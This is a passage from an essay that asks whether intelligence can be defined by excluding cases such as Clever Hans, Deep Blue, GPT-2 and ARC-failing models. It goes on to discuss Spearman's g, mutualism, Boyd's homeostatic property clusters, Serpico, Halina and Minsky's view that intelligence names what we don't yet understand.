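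This corrects the count but doesn't fully answer the complaint. Thousands of views of one toy contain much less information than thousands of pictures of different toys, and replaying a memory adds no new information from outside. Chollet's definition measures experience by the new information it contains, so by that definition the child would still be learning very efficiently. The gap is also sometimes too large to explain this way. Buckner notes that AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. That is at least 2,000 times as many.

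Buckner is more convincing about meaningless images that programs label with confidence. The programs have to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that a picture shows nothing but looks a bit like a chair. In a 2019 experiment, people who also had to choose from a list could accurately guess the programs' labels. The programs' mistakes may have looked alien largely because people and programs had been asked different questions.

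He doesn't claim to have shown that neural networks think as people do, and he leaves language out of the discussion. McCorduck makes the general point that machines don't yet think like Einstein, but "neither do most people".

Sarah Constantin applied a similar standard to language in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), which she wrote after OpenAI released text samples from GPT-2, an early language model. The samples looked normal when she skimmed them, but she found absurdities when she concentrated. Unicorns named for their single horn had four horns in the next sentence, the morning mist cleared as day turned to dusk, and scientists took brain tissue from a man's chest. Some people she knew couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look.

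She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against "humans on autopilot". She also thought that much human talk is no better. The job applicants she had interviewed all seemed bright, but most couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and she couldn't tell from conversation which ones could. Some readers objected that they could usually tell how clever someone was from a chat, and she conceded that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed.

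The essay is awkward for anyone who excluded GPT-2 for stringing together phrases that usually go together, because people do that too when their attention wanders. A critic can reasonably reply that people can concentrate when they need to and GPT-2 couldn't, but this changes the criterion from what a system usually does to what it can do at its best. The critic then has to judge machines by their best performance too, and can't exclude a model that proves theorems just because it sometimes writes nonsense.

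Constantin suggested that machine learning at the time could match effortless pattern recognition, but that deliberate attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond it. That was a sound reason to exclude GPT-2, but it doesn't exclude the models of 2026, which reason at length and have solved problems that mathematicians couldn't.

### How the six exclusions do

The table applies the five checks to one common version of each exclusion. Other versions would get different answers.

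| Exclusion | Correctly described? | Feature named? | Stated beforehand? | Predicts failures? | Humans qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clever Hans can't do arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, confirmed | Yes |
| Digger wasps can't depart from a routine | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, often wrong | Mostly |
| Block's lookup table isn't intelligent | Yes, he invented it | Vaguely | No | No | Yes |
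| Deep Blue is too narrow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, confirmed | Yes |
| Models that fail ARC can't learn new skills efficiently | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not yet shown | Partly |
| Language models only recombine text | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly wrong | Doubtful |

The exclusion of Hans does best, partly because it concerns only arithmetic and not the horse's intelligence in general. The exclusion of Deep Blue is nearly as good and also rests on one complaint. A different complaint, that Deep Blue searched "blindly", would fail the last check for the reason McDermott gave about neurons.

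The lookup table does badly on prediction because Block designed it never to fail within the hour. That doesn't matter for his purpose, which was to refute a definition. But it makes the table a poor guide to real machines, which we can judge only by what they do and what we can find out about how they work.

ARC's criterion is better than the exclusions people based on it. Chollet stated the criterion clearly and early, but the low scores of March 2026 partly reflected the test setup, and nobody has shown that those scores predict slow learning elsewhere. Humans only partly qualify, because one person might not succeed at every game.

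The claim that language models only recombine text had the merit of being testable, and the proofs of 2026 were evidence against it.

Feser's exclusion gives the fourth check nothing to test, because he would regard even a machine that stopped making mistakes as a simulation.

The medallists' criterion is better because it is older than the machines it now affects and has a testable consequence. If machines solve problems without understanding them, a model that has proved a theorem should often be unable to teach the idea behind it to a student, or to identify nearby problems that the same idea would solve. Mathematicians would have to set human authors the same task, and some of those authors would probably fail it.

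Critics who keep changing what a machine must do to count as intelligent have one good defence. Nobody has a complete list of what human intelligence involves, so they can hardly be expected to name every requirement before they have seen a machine that lacks one. If each new model turns out to lack some important human ability, critics may be right to keep saying that machines have not matched us, even if the missing ability is different each time.

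But some critics make the stronger claim that a particular kind of problem, such as reasoning about physical objects or keeping track of who knows what, will stay hard for language models. They can test this claim without moving the boundary. They can collect problems of that kind now, check that ordinary people can solve them, keep them private, and try them on each new model for the next few years.

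## Whether there is one kind to find

Ruling out thermostats, wasps and chess machines can lead everyone to the same definition only if the things that remain have something in common. All gold atoms have 79 protons, but chemists have more than one definition of an acid, and biologists may never agree on a definition of life. For intelligence, the best evidence of something in common comes from mental tests.

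### One ability behind every test

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes it as one of the most replicated findings in psychology.

Spearman proposed that a single factor, g, for general intelligence, lies behind the pattern. One common way to calculate it is to find the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share that this total captures is

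$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, their first principal component explains 46% of the variance in scores, compared with 10% if the tests are unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40–60% for human tests. It also reports that g scores from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts people's education, job performance and health.

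Separate measurements agree here, as they did for gold, which is a respectable argument for a single kind. Spearman thought of g as a form of mental energy. If he was right that one ability produces all these results, exclusion would locate a boundary between systems that have the ability and systems that only imitate some of its effects.

The same correlations can arise without a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 25, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, ten such tests would have a g factor that accounts for about 55% of the variance in their scores.

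*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes another explanation, mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted from ecology. In this account, children's abilities help each other grow, much as some species help each other thrive. Better language helps a child to reason, which in turn helps the child to learn more language. By adulthood, people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, though no single ability produced the rest.

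Even if g reflects a real ability, we can't learn from it everything that intelligence requires, because it describes only how people differ. Every runner needs a heart, but if all runners had equally good hearts, comparing their race times wouldn't show that running requires one. Likewise, a group of geniuses with identical abilities would have no g factor. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* similarly argues that g is a feature of the group tested and doesn't measure how general any one member's abilities are.

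### Differences between people and changes within one person

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) asked whether g also describes how one person's performance varies from day to day. Each of 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks on about 100 days. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory (holding and updating information in the mind) and memory for things like word lists. If performance on all nine tasks depends on one ability that rises and falls daily, a person who does unusually well on one task should do unusually well on the others that day.

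This happened much less than the differences between people would suggest. The team measured how evenly a single factor covers all nine tasks, on a scale with a maximum of 3. Differences between people scored 2.93. Day-to-day changes within a person scored 2.08 on average, and 1.06 after the team removed long-term trends such as improvement with practice. The pattern also varied from person to person.

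The result doesn't prove that people lack a general ability, because an ability that stays the same from day to day can't produce daily ups and downs, just as a person's genes can't. But it does show that we can't infer how one mind works from how people differ.

### The same statistic in mice and language models

Psychologists have found g factors in animals too, and computer scientists have found them in language models.

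| Group tested | Tests | Share that one factor captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Many different sets | 40–60% |
| Mice | 5 learning tasks | 38–43% |
| 156 language models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| 19 language models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| The same 19, allowing for release date | 5 benchmarks | 77% |

The figures for mice come from *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which also reports similar results for most of the bird species tested so far. Song sparrows were an exception, because explaining their scores took two factors. But *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* says that nobody knows whether the same mechanisms link the scores in different species. Other animals may rely more on associative learning, for example, and humans more on working out rules.

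The factor is stronger among language models than among people, but this doesn't mean that the models have more general intelligence. Newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so a sample with both will show strong correlations. Adding a few very weak models would strengthen the correlations further, even though the other models hadn't changed. Krakauer adjusts for release date, which removes some of this effect. He also notes that the models learned from much of the same text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared way of reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the source of the figure for 156 models, suggests that many benchmarks may also measure much the same thing.

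The factor may also be temporary. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies had begun to build models that specialize in reasoning. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

### Properties that keep each other company

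The philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser idea of a natural kind, the homeostatic property cluster, in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991). Such a kind is defined by a group of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to. No single property has to be present in every member.

Boyd's main example is biological species. Tigers usually have stripes, claws and four legs, but a three-legged tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Interbreeding is one of the mechanisms that keep a species' features together. Some animals will also be borderline, because one species evolves into another through populations in between. Boyd argues that drawing a sharp line through these populations would make the classification worse, since it would hide how new species arise.

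If intelligence is a cluster like this, a near miss proves less than it seemed to. Excluding the inflexible game program showed that flexibility was necessary only because every definition in that example was a list of requirements. In a cluster, the program might be excluded because it has too few of the usual properties, not because flexibility is required. A person with severe amnesia, for example, can hardly learn new facts but can still hold an intelligent conversation. Exclusion would still locate a boundary, but the boundary would be blurred, and there might be no right answer about whether a thermostat is intelligent.

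Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had argued that classifying people differs from classifying atoms because people change in response to how others classify them. In *On Boyd*, Hacking (1991) welcomed the theory of clusters but resisted extending natural kinds to human ones. His worry applies to intelligence, since measuring it can change which abilities occur together. A school may teach a child differently because of an IQ score, and AI companies train their models to do well on known benchmarks. Boyd answers that classifications affect people through ordinary causes, which scientists can study like any others.

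### Serpico's case against any kind

Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, tries applying Boyd's theory to human intelligence. In his version, an IQ score represents the cluster of properties, which includes scores on the separate parts of the test and the mental processes behind them, and g is the mechanism that holds the cluster together. This version accounts well for the fact that two people can have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as a head injury and poor schooling, and be good and bad at different things. It would be harder to explain this with a theory that requires every member to share the same properties.

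The weak point in the case for a single kind is the mechanism. Serpico argues that correlations alone don't reveal their cause, so other evidence is needed to show that g causes anything, and researchers disagree about whether such evidence exists. If g isn't a cause, then on his account IQ summarizes a mere collection of properties.

He also explains why finding what disrupts intelligence doesn't reveal what intelligence is. People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can't properly break down a substance found in many foods. Without a special diet, it builds up and harms the developing brain, which lowers IQ. That doesn't mean ordinary differences in IQ come from particular genes. The method of exclusion carries the same risk, because an excluded case may lack something that intelligence depends on but that isn't part of intelligence.

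Serpico concludes that scientists need not treat intelligence as a kind in any sense and would do better to study the separate processes. He compares looking for genes for general intelligence to looking for genes for the speed at which animals escape predators. Some animals are faster than others, but their speed depends on many traits. He also quotes van der Maas and colleagues, who point out that health has no specific genes and no particular location in the body.

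If this is right, exclusion would produce a list of separable abilities. A doctor who finds anaemia in one patient and a broken leg in another has found two ways of being unhealthy, and doesn't expect there to be a single thing that both patients lack. Similarly, Clever Hans couldn't add and Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation, and there may be no single thing that both lacked.

Serpico's argument that g may not be a cause is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a cluster. Boyd allows a cluster to have several mechanisms, and mutualism could be one of them. If language and reasoning help each other grow in every child, human abilities go together for a reason, as a tiger's features do, even if g is only a summary. But this mechanism is specific to human childhood. A crow or a language model might have many of the same abilities for other reasons, and it would be outside the kind even if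 it did well on the tests.

To show that one cluster of abilities covers many species, we would need evidence that the same abilities go together in those species. Halina reports that Cameron Buckner has suggested ways they might, but that the evidence is mixed. In great-tailed grackles, a North American bird, more flexible individuals were no better or faster at solving problems.

### An umbrella term

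Halina thinks researchers can keep the word "intelligence" as a rough guide to what they want to study, but that it is too vague for detailed work, which has to refer to specific capacities such as spatial memory.

She gives two reasons for doubting that animals can be ranked by intelligence. One is that an animal that is good at one task isn't always good at others. Clark's nutcracker, another North American bird, stores thousands of seeds for the winter and is excellent at finding them again. But it is no better than its relatives at remembering colours, and no better, or even worse, at remembering where other birds have stored food.

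More of an ability isn't always better. A patient known as AJ could recall every day of her life going back decades, and found it exhausting. Forgetting details can help people see general patterns. Children are better than adults at some problems with unfamiliar solutions, because adults prefer explanations that have worked for them before. That preference also saves adults from many bad guesses, so neither group is simply more intelligent.

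Following Halina's advice, researchers would also record the mistakes an animal makes. They can often learn more about how it solves problems from its mistakes than from its successes, since there are many ways to go wrong. Two animals that make the same pattern of errors probably use similar processes. Exclusion would again produce a list of separable abilities, but with more detail about how each one works.

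Halina defends umbrella terms by quoting the philosopher Colin Allen, who notes that people could usefully study samples of soft, yellow metal before anyone had defined "gold" precisely. The example is also a reason not to give up on finding a single kind of intelligence, because the soft, yellow metal turned out to be a single kind. Calling intelligence an umbrella term reflects what we know now, and Halina expects research on specific capacities to improve our understanding of the wider concept.

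Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the question of intelligence when evaluating language models. They propose measuring generality, meaning how well a model performs on average across a wide range of tasks, without assuming any hidden property that explains the result. They point out that people did not always prefer the answers of models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles. Their proposal suits a company choosing a model, because the company knows what tasks it has. But someone has to choose the tasks, and a person who wants to know whether a crow is intelligent has no list of tasks to start from.

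### A judgement shaped by human expectations

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence depends partly on the observer. They say that people call something intelligent when it solves a problem in an unexpected way. Intelligence catches our attention, as beauty does, because noticing it was useful to our ancestors. They couldn't fight a leopard barehanded, so it helped to notice which of their neighbours had found a way to survive one.

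California ground squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, which looks clever. They also freeze in front of cars, which looks stupid, although freezing is a good way to hide from predators that notice movement. Desmond and Haslam think both behaviours help squirrels survive, and that one looks more intelligent than the other because of how people judge them.

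On this view, what we rule out as unintelligent would reflect our expectations. A chess machine stops seeming intelligent once nobody is surprised that it wins, so we should expect the boundary to drift and not treat the drift as a mistake.

Surprise alone can't explain why people call something intelligent. Nobody is surprised when an experienced mathematician solves an equation, and people still call mathematicians intelligent. Desmond and Haslam's other comparison, with a rainbow, fits better. A rainbow appears only to someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the raindrops, but physicists can say exactly what that angle is. Something can depend on an observer and still follow rules that others can check. Desmond and Haslam also say that planning, language and tool use develop together in human children, so their account is compatible with a cluster of abilities in humans. They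 mainly object to expecting the same cluster in a sea otter or a chatbot.

### A name for what we don't understand

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave the most sceptical answer. In *Intelligence*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that our minds contain processes for solving problems we find difficult, and that intelligence is our name for "whichever of those processes we don't yet understand". He compared it to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as someone discovers them. On this view, ruling things out would only record which processes we don't yet understand, and saying that a chess program isn't intelligent would mean only that we know how it works.

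Minsky doesn't follow this definition when he rules things out. He says beavers don't solve the problem of building dams, because they use evolved procedures that no beaver works out for itself. He also says evolution is too slow to be intelligent. Neither reason depends on how well anyone understands beavers or evolution. Even if scientists knew nothing about a beaver's brain, he could still say that the beaver hadn't invented the dam.

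His definition predicts that people will stop calling a mental process intelligence once they understand how it works. Chess programs give this some support, since people did lose respect for them. Human thought is a better test, because neuroscientists and psychologists have learned a good deal about it since 1986.

Researchers, at least, have mostly reacted in the opposite way. Serpico describes how some tried to show that g was a valid measure by connecting it with working memory, processing speed and brain size. They thought that finding a basis in the brain would make general intelligence more real, whereas Minsky's definition implies that general intelligence would then disappear. Psychologists can measure the limits of working memory, for example, and describe many of its operations, yet they still regard it as part of intelligence. In the study by Schmiedek and colleagues, working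 memory was statistically indistinguishable from the general factor, and some theories treat it as the main source of the ability to solve new problems.

A defender of Minsky could reply that this understanding is still shallow. Nobody can explain step by step how a brain finds a proof, so perhaps people will stop calling even the most impressive kinds of thinking intelligent once somebody can. That is possible, but not understanding how a machine works isn't enough to make people call it intelligent, as the dispute over language models shows. That dispute doesn't refute Minsky, though, because he was writing about human minds.

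Explaining how a behavior works also seems to make it look less intelligent when an animal does it than when a human does. Desmond and Haslam observe that when ants do something clever by following chemical signals, people decide that it doesn't really count. When a person does the same thing, people say that the brain simulated the possible results and chose the best. Both explanations describe a mechanism, but people deny credit only to the ants. Douglas Hofstadter came to see the human mind as less mysterious, but even he didn't conclude that people are unintelligent.

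Scott Alexander's suggestion that intelligence always consists of unintelligent parts fits these reactions better, because on his view people can understand the parts and still call the whole intelligent. The comparison with Africa is consistent with this too, since mapping the continent changed what was unexplored but did not change the rivers, and the people who lived beside them had never thought of them as undiscovered.

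Researchers' opinions are not good evidence of how the public regards human thought, but an experiment could test this directly. Psychologists could show people a solution to a difficult puzzle and tell them it came from a person, a crow or a machine. Half of the participants would also read how the solver's brain or program found it, with the same steps in every case. If Minsky is right, the explanation should lower ratings of intelligence for all three solvers. If it lowers them only for the crow and the machine, people are applying a stricter standard to anything that isn't human.
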